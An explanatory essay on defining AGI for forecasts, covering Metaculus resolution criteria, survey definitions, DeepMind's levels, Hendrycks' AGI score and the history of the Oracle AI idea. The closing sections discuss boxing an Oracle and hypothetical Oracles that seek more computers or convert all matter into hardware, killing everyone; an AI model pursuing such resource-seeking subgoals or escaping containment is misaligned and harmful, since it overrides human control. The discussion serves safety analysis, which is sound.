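# Defining AGI by what a system can do or by what it was built for, and the problem an Oracle AI poses for forecasts

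## What is a forecast of AGI a forecast of?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. Researchers agree on little beyond that, but they and many others forecast when AGI will arrive. Some answer surveys, some post probabilities on forecasting websites, and some extrapolate trends in computing power. To produce a date, a forecaster needs a rule for deciding whether AGI has arrived, and forecasters use different rules.

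Suppose a company builds a machine that answers any scientific or practical question better than any human expert. A doctor can describe a patient and get the right diagnosis, and an engineer can ask for a cheaper battery and get a recipe that works. The machine only answers questions, and doesn't send messages, run a laboratory or start projects. Researchers call such a system an Oracle AI. Two forecasters both expect an Oracle AI in 2032 and a system that can carry out whole projects in 2038. One counts the Oracle AI as AGI because it beats people in every subject, and so forecasts AGI in 2032. The other thinks a system that never acts is not AGI, and so forecasts AGI in 2038. Their forecasts differ by six years only because they define AGI differently.

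Some forecasters already treat the two events as separate. On the forecasting website Metaculus, Haifisch asked *Will an oracle superintelligence be developed before a general superintelligence?* (A superintelligence far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.) In October 2024 the 149 people who had answered gave the oracle a 77% chance of coming first. The wording makes sense only if an oracle, however clever, is not a "general" superintelligence, and the first forecaster would reject that.

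In a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that a system could excel across many cognitive domains, and so count as AGI on an economic definition, without autonomously pursuing any goals. They attribute much, but not all, of the apparent disagreement about dates to definitions. People with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. Sarma and colleagues also distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably affects society. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right. This distinction doesn't explain the gap between 2032 and 2038, because both of those forecasters are predicting when a system will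 first exist.

### How a forecasting question works

A forecasting question is a question about the future, written so that someone can later settle it and score the forecasts. Its resolution criteria are the written conditions for settling it. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract, because forecasters who take part accept them as the statement of what they are predicting and how the site will judge them. Later, an administrator compares the criteria with the facts and "resolves" the question.

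A common way to score a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A lower score is better. The political scientist Philip Tetlock led a team that won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Tetlock (2015) explained in *Edge Master Class 2015* that the score gives people a reason to report the probability they believe.

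That only works if everyone is forecasting the same event. Suppose the question is "Will AGI exist by the end of 2035?" Both forecasters from the opening case give the question-answering machine an 80% chance of existing by then, and the project-running system 20%. The first counts the machine as AGI and therefore enters 80%, while the second counts only the project-running system and enters 20%. Suppose the machine arrives and the other system doesn't. If the administrator decides that the machine is AGI, the first forecaster scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the second (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If the administrator decides that it isn't, the scores are reversed. The forecasters' ranking therefore depends entirely on what the administrator counts as AGI, even though they gave each system the same probability.

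Metaculus acknowledges that if two careful readers reasonably interpret a question differently, one of them will probably get a poor score through no fault of their own, and the forecasts will be less informative. The site can resolve a question as "Ambiguous" when the facts are unclear, or "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question isn't. An Oracle would probably lead to an annulment, because everyone could know exactly what the machine did. Annulment is fair to the forecasters, but it leaves the question unscored.

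A forecaster answers a "when" question by spreading probability over a range of dates, and the median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. A median of 2032 is therefore a much weaker claim than "it will happen in 2032". A median can also hide a lot of uncertainty. Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020) is about the wait for the first superintelligent oracle. In February 2025 the median of its 233 forecasters was 19.1 months, but they put a quarter of the probability below 5 months and a quarter above 98 months, including 14.6% beyond thirty years. The count also starts at "weak AGI", so forecasters who define that term differently count from different dates.

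### From a vague word to testable conditions

Tetlock's remedy for vagueness is the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who could see the future could say definitely whether the event happened, without asking what the words mean. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* include a question that has trouble passing, about whether an AI will show a goal that its human creators did not supply. A clairvoyant could watch everything the system ever did and still not know what counts as a goal, or how to tell a goal its creators supplied from one they did not.

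Even ordinary words can make a forecast hard to resolve. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a bet that Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris made in 2016 on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a cultured-meat dish for under $100 by the end of 2021. Near the deadline it was unclear what "regularly sells" meant or what counted as a restaurant, and the dispute went to an arbiter. "AGI" is much more ambiguous than "restaurant", and *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions, uses it as an example of an ambiguous term.

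The same guide warns that precise conditions can lead to spurious resolutions, which satisfy the wording but miss the point. For example, people ask about a deadly incident in the South China Sea because they worry about conflict there, but a battleship accidentally running over a fishing boat could resolve the question. Sarma and colleagues expect a more systematic error for AGI. A platform has to replace "AGI" with criteria it can verify, and these are narrower than most people's idea of AGI and so easier to meet. They think this probably makes dates on such platforms earlier than those from expert surveys.

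Tetlock calls this a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Policymakers want to know whether China will become more aggressive, but a forecasting tournament can only score smaller questions, such as whether there will be a clash around particular islands. The proposal is to ask a cluster of small questions that each bear on the large one. The political scientist Margaret Levi objected that the separate answers might not add up to an answer to the large question. Tetlock accepted this and claimed only that they should shift the odds on the large question. This is still useful for AGI, because two people who will never agree on what the word means can agree to forecast separately what a machine will be able to answer and what it will be able to do.

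### A term that began without a test

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel spread the term "AGI" but did not invent it. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel says that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 with the provisional title "Real AI". That title seemed too controversial, so he asked friends for a better one, and Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Years later someone pointed out that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about future arms races. Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that reason with general knowledge, and that people could use in almost any part of industrial or military operations that needs human intelligence. His description covers both a machine's internal complexity and what it can do. He added that such systems need not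 be conscious or modelled on the brain, as long as they could replace human brains in this work.

The term "AGI" caught on as the name for an ambition. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that it appealed to researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took it as an insult to everyone else in the field. People could use the term in either sense without saying how they would recognise success.

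AGI still has no agreed definition, as *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes, and many of the proposed ones come from the companies that build the systems. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or what resources each side may use, and concludes that the phrase cannot serve as a theoretical definition. That conclusion is too strong for forecasting, because a question writer can specify practising physicians, a set of unseen cases and an hour per case. Others may dislike those choices, but they would have a defined outcome to forecast.

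Without a shared test, people reach opposite conclusions about the same systems. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that AGI may have arrived, or become imminent, with its model Astra. Musser replied in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that by some older definitions AGI had arrived years before, while by others AI systems still lacked essential faculties. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) describes an earlier dispute, over a 2023 claim to have seen "sparks" of AGI in a language model. Like the two forecasters with their Oracle, the two sides largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted.

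### Capability definitions and design definitions

Under a capability definition, any system that performs well enough is an AGI, regardless of how or why its makers built it. A design definition also requires that they built it in a certain way or for a certain purpose.

The forecaster who said 2032 is using a capability definition. The one who said 2038 could be using either a capability definition or a design definition. This forecaster may object that the machine could not carry out a project. That is a claim about capability, and someone could test it by giving the machine a harness (software that provides a model with memory, tools and repeated turns) and assigning it a project. Or the forecaster may object that nobody built the machine to pursue anything. That objection implies a design definition, and a successful project would not change the forecaster's mind.

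The two objections are easy to confuse because "agent" is nearly as unsettled a term as "AGI". Here, "agent" means a system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition in the literature. In their own framework, a system can be more or less of an agent along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time.

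"Design" is also ambiguous. It can refer to a system's intended purpose, its training, its internal structure or the actions its operators permit, and these can vary separately.

A system's intended purpose is what its makers wanted it for. That is a poor guide to what the system can do, since people can find uses for it that its makers never planned. Training is the process that produced the system's abilities. A language model, for example, learns by predicting the next word of a text, which is rarely what its users want from it.

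Internal structure is what happens inside the system as it works. Lassiter and Bent describe an old distinction between deliberative systems, which reason over an internal model of the world, and reactive systems, which have only rules linking conditions to actions. Two machines could give identical answers even if only one of them compared plans, and someone who saw only the answers might never learn which one did. This makes structure awkward to use in a forecasting question. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about fifteen minutes to resolve, and inspecting the internals of a company's model would take far longer.

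A system's permitted actions are what its operators let its outputs do. The operators may only show its text on a screen, or they may let it call software tools that fetch and send information. They can change this in an afternoon without altering the model.

An AI that "only answers questions" may be one of two quite different machines. One is connected only to a screen, and might become an agent if its operators gave it tools. The other has no internal machinery for pursuing a goal, so tools alone might do very little to make it an agent. A forecaster who excludes Oracles from AGI should say which kind they mean.

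### Three limits called "narrow"

The usual opposite of "general" is "narrow", and people use that word for three separate limits.

How well a system performs is separate from how many subjects it covers, and a narrow system in the strict sense is one that covers few. Musser's example is the pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for anything else. The first large language models were general but barely articulate.

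A limit on a system's outputs is different from a limit on the subjects it knows about. The Oracle in the opening case covers every subject but only produces answers, while a warehouse robot can act but knows about little except shelves. Calling both of them narrow hides how little they have in common.

Developers can also limit a system's training to the tasks that will later be used to test it. Mitchell complains in Scientific American that the bar exam and similar tests cannot distinguish a system that regurgitates its training data from one with flexible ability. A high score therefore doesn't show that a machine can do what a person with the same score could do. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) contrasts "can it do X" with "can it learn to do X", and warns that a collection of narrow abilities, however large, is not obviously general intelligence.

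Training on a single task does not necessarily produce this limit. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues in Musser's article that predicting the next word is a special task, because doing it well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. The resulting model can respond to an open-ended range of requests. Joscha Bach, another researcher quoted there, thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the whole internet first. Someone could share his objection to how the system learned and still agree about everything it can do.

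An Oracle's outputs are limited by definition, but the one in the opening case can answer questions on any subject. Whether its training was limited is less obvious, since a developer could train a machine on every question the examiners were likely to ask. That machine would fail on questions nobody had thought of. This Oracle answers those better than any expert, so memorised answers can't fully explain its success.

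## How have forecasters defined AGI?

Most definitions of AGI that forecasters use look like capability definitions, but several also contain a design clause, a condition on how the system learned, how its parts fit together or how independently it works. Under such a definition, one machine can count as AGI while another with identical scores does not, because only the first satisfies the design clause.

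There is no generally accepted test for AGI, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) confirms, so some forecasters wrote their own lists of tests. Others described the work a machine would have to take over, or built a scale and marked a point on it as AGI.

### Two lists of tests on Metaculus

In January 2020 Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked Metaculus forecasters for the date of the first system that could do four things, all easy for a typical college-educated person. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the conditions:

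- The system reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots. In a Turing test, judges talk to a machine and to people and try to tell which is which.
- It scores at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas. These are sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can interpret, such as "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big."
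- It matches the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US university entrance exam, working only from images of the pages. Its training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams.
- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the ordinary controls, and explores all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The question originally presented these as conditions for "an artificial general intelligence". Metaculus now uses the more modest title "weakly general AI" for the same tests, though the old phrase is still in the page's web address.

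*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) identifies the Turing test as the hardest condition, because it is the only one in which people try to make the system fail. It is also the vaguest condition. Metaculus' separate question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) resolved as "Ambiguous". The silver medal was never awarded, so whoever rules on whether weakly general AI has arrived may have to judge what would have won it.

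Seven months later Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, set harder tests. Matthew Barnett, a forecaster, required only that some humans could do each of them. A copy on another forecasting site, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, preserves an older wording:

- The system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test. The judges can exchange text, images and audio with it, and they do their best to expose it.
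- With suitable robotic hardware and instructions written for people, it autonomously assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent.
- On a large set of exam questions compiled by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, it averages at least 90% and gets at least 75% in every subject.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, with its first answer to each.

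Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised*, a later copy, shows that by February 2026 the 75% minimum had been removed and only the average remained. The exam set covers 57 subjects, with four possible answers to each question. A system could score 95% in 53 subjects and 25%, the same as guessing, in the other four, and still average just over 90%. It would have failed under the older wording. The Manifold market is meant to follow Metaculus, but its listed conditions describe a stricter test than the current one.

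Some forecasters object that the tasks on both lists are short. A system might complete all of them and still be unable to replace an office worker, whose projects can last for months. The lists could also be too strict. A system that had automated all office work would not count as general AI under Barnett's question until it could also build the model car.

### Conditions on training and structure

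The limit of ten SAT exams is a condition on training. It is probably meant to exclude systems that remember old exam papers, which is the problem Mitchell raised about the bar exam. Anthony allowed any amount of practice on other mathematics problems, as long as they were distinct from SAT questions. A system that had seen twelve exams could fail this condition even if it scored higher than one that had seen nine.

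That makes the condition hard to check. An examiner can grade a model's answers, but only the developer knows what was in the training data, and AI companies seldom publish that. Training data drawn from a large part of the web probably includes more than ten SAT exams. To meet the condition, a company might have to train a new model with the exams filtered out, which it has little commercial reason to do.

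The limit of 100 hours on *Montezuma's Revenge* also concerns how the system acquired its skill. A program that had practised for ten thousand hours would fail even if it played perfectly. Here, though, an examiner could time a system that had never seen the game, so the limit can serve as a test of the ability to learn. Some researchers equate intelligence with this ability. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, which Aguilera Briones treats as a different quantity from performance. On Chollet's view, a limit on practice should be central to a definition of AGI.

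Both Metaculus questions also require "a single unified software system", integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or to report its progress while it plays the game or assembles the car. Both state that this requirement is meant to exclude a system "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks" like the ones on the list. Introspection is not really the point, and the system's explanations serve as evidence about its internal structure.

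Without the clause, a developer could pass every test on the list by combining four narrow programs with a switch that sends each test to the right one, but the combined system would be useless for anything else. A single system that does all four tasks without special parts for each can probably do many tasks that nobody listed. The clause is thus a substitute for further capability tests, and a longer list that included surprise tasks would serve some of the same purpose.

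The requirement that a system be unified is harder to apply between these cases. Suppose a language model reads the assembly instructions, plans the steps and passes each movement to a separate model that controls the robot's hands. The language model can report on progress throughout. Neither question specifies how much specialisation is allowed, so one expert could call this a unified system and another could call it two.

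### Who settles the Metaculus questions

Metaculus counts weakly general AI as having arrived when someone demonstrates a system that meets the conditions, or when a system's developers make a "confident credible statement" that it can meet them. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote.

Barnett's question can also be resolved by a demonstration or a statement from the developers. The committee's vote is a third way to resolve it, and the committee doesn't have to wait for a dispute. Metaculus administrators separately judge whether the Turing test was well designed.

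Accepting a developer's word removes the need for a public demonstration, and for the SAT clause it may be the only evidence available. It also gives companies that benefit from announcing AGI a say in whether it has been achieved. Aguilera Briones argues that anyone assessing a definition should ask who wrote it, who profits from it and who certifies the result. A company with an interest in the result is a worse judge of it, though its claim may still be true. The word "credible" offers some protection, but neither question explains who decides what is credible.

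For both questions, the resolution date is the day the public first learned of the system and its capabilities, though the ruling can come later. A committee meeting in 2028 could decide that weakly general AI had arrived in 2026, so an open question does not prove that the event has not happened yet. Metaculus still listed both questions as open in 2026.

### One long conversation

Barnett later proposed a simpler definition, which he considered clearer and more thorough. He asked on Metaculus when an AI would first pass a "long, informed, adversarial Turing test". "Long" means that the AI talks to the judges for at least two hours. "Informed" means that the judges and the human contestants have expert knowledge of AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means that the judges try to identify the machine and the human contestants try to prove that they are human.

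The system passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the people. With five people, this means at least half of the judges must rank at least one person below the machine. If the judges could not tell the machine from the people, about one in six would rank it last by chance, but the rule lets it pass even if half of them do. A machine can therefore pass while being noticeably less convincing than a person.

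This test is broad because the judges choose what to ask. A developer can prepare a system for a published list of tasks, but an expert with two hours could pose a riddle, show the system a photograph or ask it to learn an invented game. Manifold's market *AGI When?*, which supplies the date for a clock on the site's AI page, refers readers to Barnett's question for proposed criteria.

None of the conditions concerns how developers built or trained the system, but training can still affect the result for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Many companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a judge could ask for instructions for a chemical weapon and identify the model by the style of its refusal. A very able model might fail for that reason alone. The question also resolves only when somebody has arranged the test and a credible document reports a pass. Metaculus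 administrators judge whether the test met the criteria, and they try to exclude any test that involved cheating or conflicts of interest.

### Definitions based on work

Older descriptions of a generally intelligent machine included physical jobs. In 1970, according to Scientific American, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. A later proposal, often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, required a machine to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. Mitchell explains in the same article that when robots continued to struggle with objects, common definitions narrowed to cognitive tasks, and then to what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

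Surveys of AI researchers kept the wider scope. Their questions are usually about "high-level machine intelligence", and Aguilera Briones gives the definition as "unaided machines accomplishing every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Unaided" excludes teams in which people do part of the job. "More cheaply" adds a condition on cost, so a machine that outperformed every surgeon at ten times the price would not qualify. The plural "machines" allows the tasks to be divided among systems, so a million specialised machines could together satisfy the definition, although the Metaculus clause on unified systems would exclude them.

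The surveys also include a question about "full automation of labor", which concerns whole occupations instead of separate tasks. An occupation is made of tasks, so machines that could do every task more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. Yet in the survey Aguilera Briones cites, the median date for full automation was 69 years later than the median for high-level machine intelligence. Researchers were evidently responding to something in the wording besides the literal conditions. Because a survey only records opinions, nobody has to decide whether either condition has been met.

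In November 2020, a post on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers interested in AI risk, collected predictions about AGI. It defined AGI as a unified system that "at least matches any human's ability" at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Taken literally, "any human" means the system has to equal the best tax lawyer at tax law and the best chemist at chemistry. The Metaculus question on weakly general AI sets a lower standard, with tasks that a typical graduate finds easy. The post did not explain "unified" or specify who would decide whether a system qualifies.

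The LessWrong post did keep one design question, the method used to build AGI, out of its definition, so readers who disagreed about the method could still forecast the same event. A separate question covered whether AGI would come from deep learning with small variations, from one to three further insights of similar importance, or from more than three. Deep learning is the training of large artificial neural networks, the method behind current language models.

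OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Most of this definition is about capability. The charter does not list the work or explain how to measure "most", and counting jobs, hours worked or wages paid could give different answers.

"Highly autonomous" could describe either an ability or the way people operate the system. An examiner could test for the ability by giving the system a month's work, leaving it alone and inspecting the result. Under the second meaning, a model that needed approval before every step would not be AGI, but the same model would become AGI when its operators removed the requirement. The charter does not specify which meaning applies, and whether an Oracle AI counts as AGI could depend on it.

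In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". To keep that promise, OpenAI would need to forecast AGI using the charter's definition, which doesn't include a test for whether a system qualifies.

Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, describes an October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that required an independent panel of experts to confirm any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Confirmation would have ended OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft and could have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. In April 2026 the companies replaced these triggers with fixed dates, apparently to avoid arguing about what AGI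 means.

In a 2024 interview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time. In April 2026, he restated the company's mission in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He repeated the promise that AGI would benefit all of humanity but did not define AGI.

### Levels of performance

Of the main definitions, Google DeepMind's most deliberately avoids requirements about a system's design. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies systems by what they can do, not by the processes that produce the result. Meredith Ringel Morris told Scientific American that how models achieve their outputs raises important scientific questions, but that the team wanted a practical definition. According to the technology site The Decoder, a system only has to demonstrate the required performance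 and doesn't have to be deployed.

The framework has two main scales. One is generality, which separates narrow systems from general ones. The other is performance. An "Emerging" AGI equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled person. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the thresholds above that:

- "Competent" means the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks.
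- "Expert" means the 90th percentile.
- "Virtuoso", which Morris and colleagues later renamed "Exceptional", means the 99th.
- "Superhuman" means better than everyone.

The words "skilled adults" make the definition much harder to meet. Most adults cannot translate Japanese at all, so the median adult would be easy to outperform, but the median Japanese translator is a professional.

A forecaster who uses this framework still has to choose a level. Aguilera Briones identifies "Competent AGI" as the level closest to what most people had previously meant by "AGI". Autonomy has a separate scale, so a system's level of AGI doesn't depend on how independently it works, whereas OpenAI's charter combines autonomy and capability in one phrase. Morris and colleagues leave room for a future clause about design, noting in a footnote that better methods for examining a model's internals might one day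 make measures of process relevant.

The framework's weakness is that it contains no test. As Scientific American notes, Morris and colleagues do not specify which tasks to use, how many separate a general system from a narrow one, or how to compare systems with humans. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the levels with a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. It finds that existing tests still do not cover the full range of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

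### A score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, give much more detailed conditions. They define AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". To score this, they use ten broad abilities based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system with all 100 points is an AGI. They divide the ten abilities into narrower ones and test each with tasks adapted from those that psychologists give to people. General knowledge, for instance, consists of five subjects worth 2 points each.

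They published scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
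| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These are still the only totals on the website of Hendrycks and colleagues, so the latest official score is for a model from 2025. Anyone can assess a newer model, because the definition specifies tasks and lets the assessor use the best tests available. However, two careful assessors could choose different tests and reach different totals.

Adding up points also lets strength in one area hide a failure in another. A system with full marks for nine abilities and no capacity to form lasting memories would score 90. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an extreme deficiency in one faculty usually causes serious overall impairment in people, and that a measure of AGI should reflect this. One stricter method would be to multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root. GPT-5's total would then be zero, because it scored zero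 for long-term memory storage.

Under either method, a system needs full marks for everything to reach 100, but the choice of method matters to a forecaster who extrapolates from past scores. The rise from 27 to 57 looks like steady progress towards AGI, but under the stricter method both models would score zero, leaving no trend to extrapolate.

The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues includes a design clause that is easy to miss. They want to know whether a system has the underlying abilities that people have, so they do not rely only on general tasks that it might solve through "compensatory strategies". For example, a model that cannot form lasting memories might reread a transcript of everything its user had ever told it. The user might notice no difference, and the model would still satisfy a pure capability definition. Hendrycks and colleagues look for the missing ability by choosing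 tasks that would reveal its absence, not by inspecting the model's internals, so their clause is weaker than a requirement for a particular structure.

### The design clauses compared

Even definitions that don't consider what a system was designed for can lead to different conclusions, because they measure different things. Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definition using sources from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under the family based on task performance. Under the economic family, it could not be judged without evidence that machines were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones worked alone in choosing and scoring the definitions, so another assessor might classify some of them differently.

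Five of the nine definitions in the table below contain a design clause, if "highly autonomous" counts as one. These clauses concern training, structure and independence. None of the nine definitions mentions what the makers built the system for, so a forecaster who excludes an Oracle AI because of its purpose is adding a condition.

| Definition | What it tests | Design clauses | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
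| Weakly general AI, Anthony | Turing test, Winograd schemas, SAT mathematics, *Montezuma's Revenge* | "Unified" system; fewer than ten SAT exams in training; less than 100 hours of play | A demonstration or the developers' credible statement; in a dispute, the question's author and two experts |
| General AI, Barnett | Adversarial Turing test, model-car assembly, exam questions, programming | "Unified" system | A demonstration, the developers' credible statement or a committee vote; administrators assess the Turing test |
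| Long, informed, adversarial Turing test, Barnett | Two hours of conversation with expert judges | None | Metaculus administrators |
| High-level machine intelligence, expert surveys | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | None; "unaided" excludes human help | Nobody; respondents interpret it |
| Full automation of labor, expert surveys | Every occupation | None | Nobody; respondents interpret it |
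| LessWrong post, November 2020 | Almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks, at the level of any human | "Unified" system, unexplained | Nobody named |
| Charter, OpenAI | Most economically valuable work | "Highly autonomous", if it describes how people operate the system | Nobody named; an expert panel under the Microsoft contract from October 2025 to April 2026 |
| Levels of AGI, Morris and colleagues | Performance relative to skilled adults on most non-physical tasks | None | Nobody named |
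| AGI score, Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult | Underlying abilities, not "compensatory strategies" | Any assessor |

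## What is an Oracle AI?

An Oracle AI only answers questions. A system might be limited to this for several reasons. Its makers may have intended it only to answer questions, its architecture may be unable to produce anything else, it may have no goals to pursue, or its operators may not let it act.

### Where the idea came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name "Oracle AI", according to LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI*. EA Forum's *Oracle AI* also credits him, but adds "apparently". Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, complained in *Dreams of Friendliness* that someone proposed the idea "every now and then". He added in a comment that he reconsidered it every year or so because Bostrom thought it might be important.

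The appeal of an Oracle AI was safety. A superintelligence acting on its own might use its enormous power to pursue a badly chosen goal. If it only answered questions, people could at least read the answers before acting on them.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, defined an Oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They examined ways to control one and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Their definition counts answering as a way of acting. For example, an engineer who asks for a cheaper battery may well build whatever the Oracle describes. The definition doesn't restrict the system's goals or internal workings.

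Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the research institute where Yudkowsky worked, made goals the main dividing line. Muehlhauser (2012), in *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs*, built on an old draft by Daniel Dewey and split the proposals into two groups. As LessWrong summarises them, "True Oracular AIs" have goals, namely to supply the information people ask for and nothing else. "Oracular non-AIs" have no goals and simply compute outputs from inputs. The second group has three informal subtypes:

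- An Advisor gathers data about the world and works out what people ought to do.
- A Question-Answerer also gathers data, but starts from a particular question.
- A Predictor takes a body of data and gives probabilities for future data.

Muehlhauser argued that both groups were either unsafe or as hard to build safely as a "Friendly AI", one that reliably acts on human values. The label "non-AIs" matters more for forecasting. This taxonomy defines an AI purely by its design, as a goal-oriented agent, so a machine without goals could outperform every doctor and engineer and still not be an AI, let alone an AGI.

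Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes oracles from three other types of system. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate and pursues long-range objectives without needing commands. A tool is software that is not designed to pursue goals. If asked for a better battery, an oracle would explain how to make one, while a genie would make it. A sovereign with a mandate to improve the energy supply might decide for itself that the world needed better batteries.

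Oracles, genies and sovereigns differ in how much they do between instructions, whereas a tool is defined by its lack of goals. So one system could be both an oracle and a tool. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI safety, instead classifies oracles as a subtype of genie. On that view, an oracle has goals, which its user sets one question at a time.

### Four meanings of "oracle"

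These definitions mix four conditions. LessWrong's definition, for example, combines two of them, that an oracle is "designed for only answering questions" and that it cannot act.

A system is *built to answer* if its makers wanted it to give answers. It is *able only to output answers* if its design rules out any other output, as in a network whose only output is a probability. It is *without goals about the world* if nothing inside it ranks one state of the world above another. It is *not permitted to act* if its operators send its outputs only to a reader.

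The four conditions can come apart, as these imaginary systems show:

| System | Built to answer | Able only to output answers | Without goals about the world | Not permitted to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A route planner that displays a map | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An agent built to run a company, now sealed in an isolated computer and used as a consultant | No | No | No | Yes |
| A question-answerer that gives the answers most likely to win it more computers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
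| A risk estimator whose output automatically stops a machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Much of the early discussion concerned machines like the sealed agent. Arbital notes that people often assume an oracle is "boxed", meaning physically and electronically isolated, and sometimes equate studying oracles with studying boxed ones. The sealed agent is limited to giving answers only because its operators have cut off its other ways of acting, and they could reconnect it.

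A system that writes text could act if it were permitted to, because its text could be a command for a computer to run. A network that returns one number is more firmly limited, although the risk estimator shows that even a number can trigger an action.

### The argument that an Oracle needs goals

People who propose an Oracle often say it wouldn't need goals, because it would just answer questions. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky replied that an AI needs goals "in order to decide how to think".

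A hard question has a vast number of possible answers, almost all of them wrong. To find a good one, a system has to choose what information to gather, what to extract from it and which lines of reasoning to follow. Yudkowsky also assumed that the system would have to improve its own code to become superintelligent. A random arrangement of computer memory would do none of this, so some process must steer the system towards a very small target. He called this steering "optimization pressure" and considered it a quibble whether to call it a goal.

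He thought people overlook the steering because answering a question feels effortless. Someone who says "7:30" when asked the time doesn't notice wanting anything, but the answer depends on a highly organised brain, a watch they bought and the skill of turning their head to look at it.

The danger comes from the subgoals that help a system answer questions, such as finding efficient methods and acquiring information. In an extreme version on LessWrong, an Oracle turns all the matter outside its box into computing hardware to get a more accurate answer, and kills everyone in the process. Yudkowsky's example was a universe filled with tiny users asking questions that are quick to answer.

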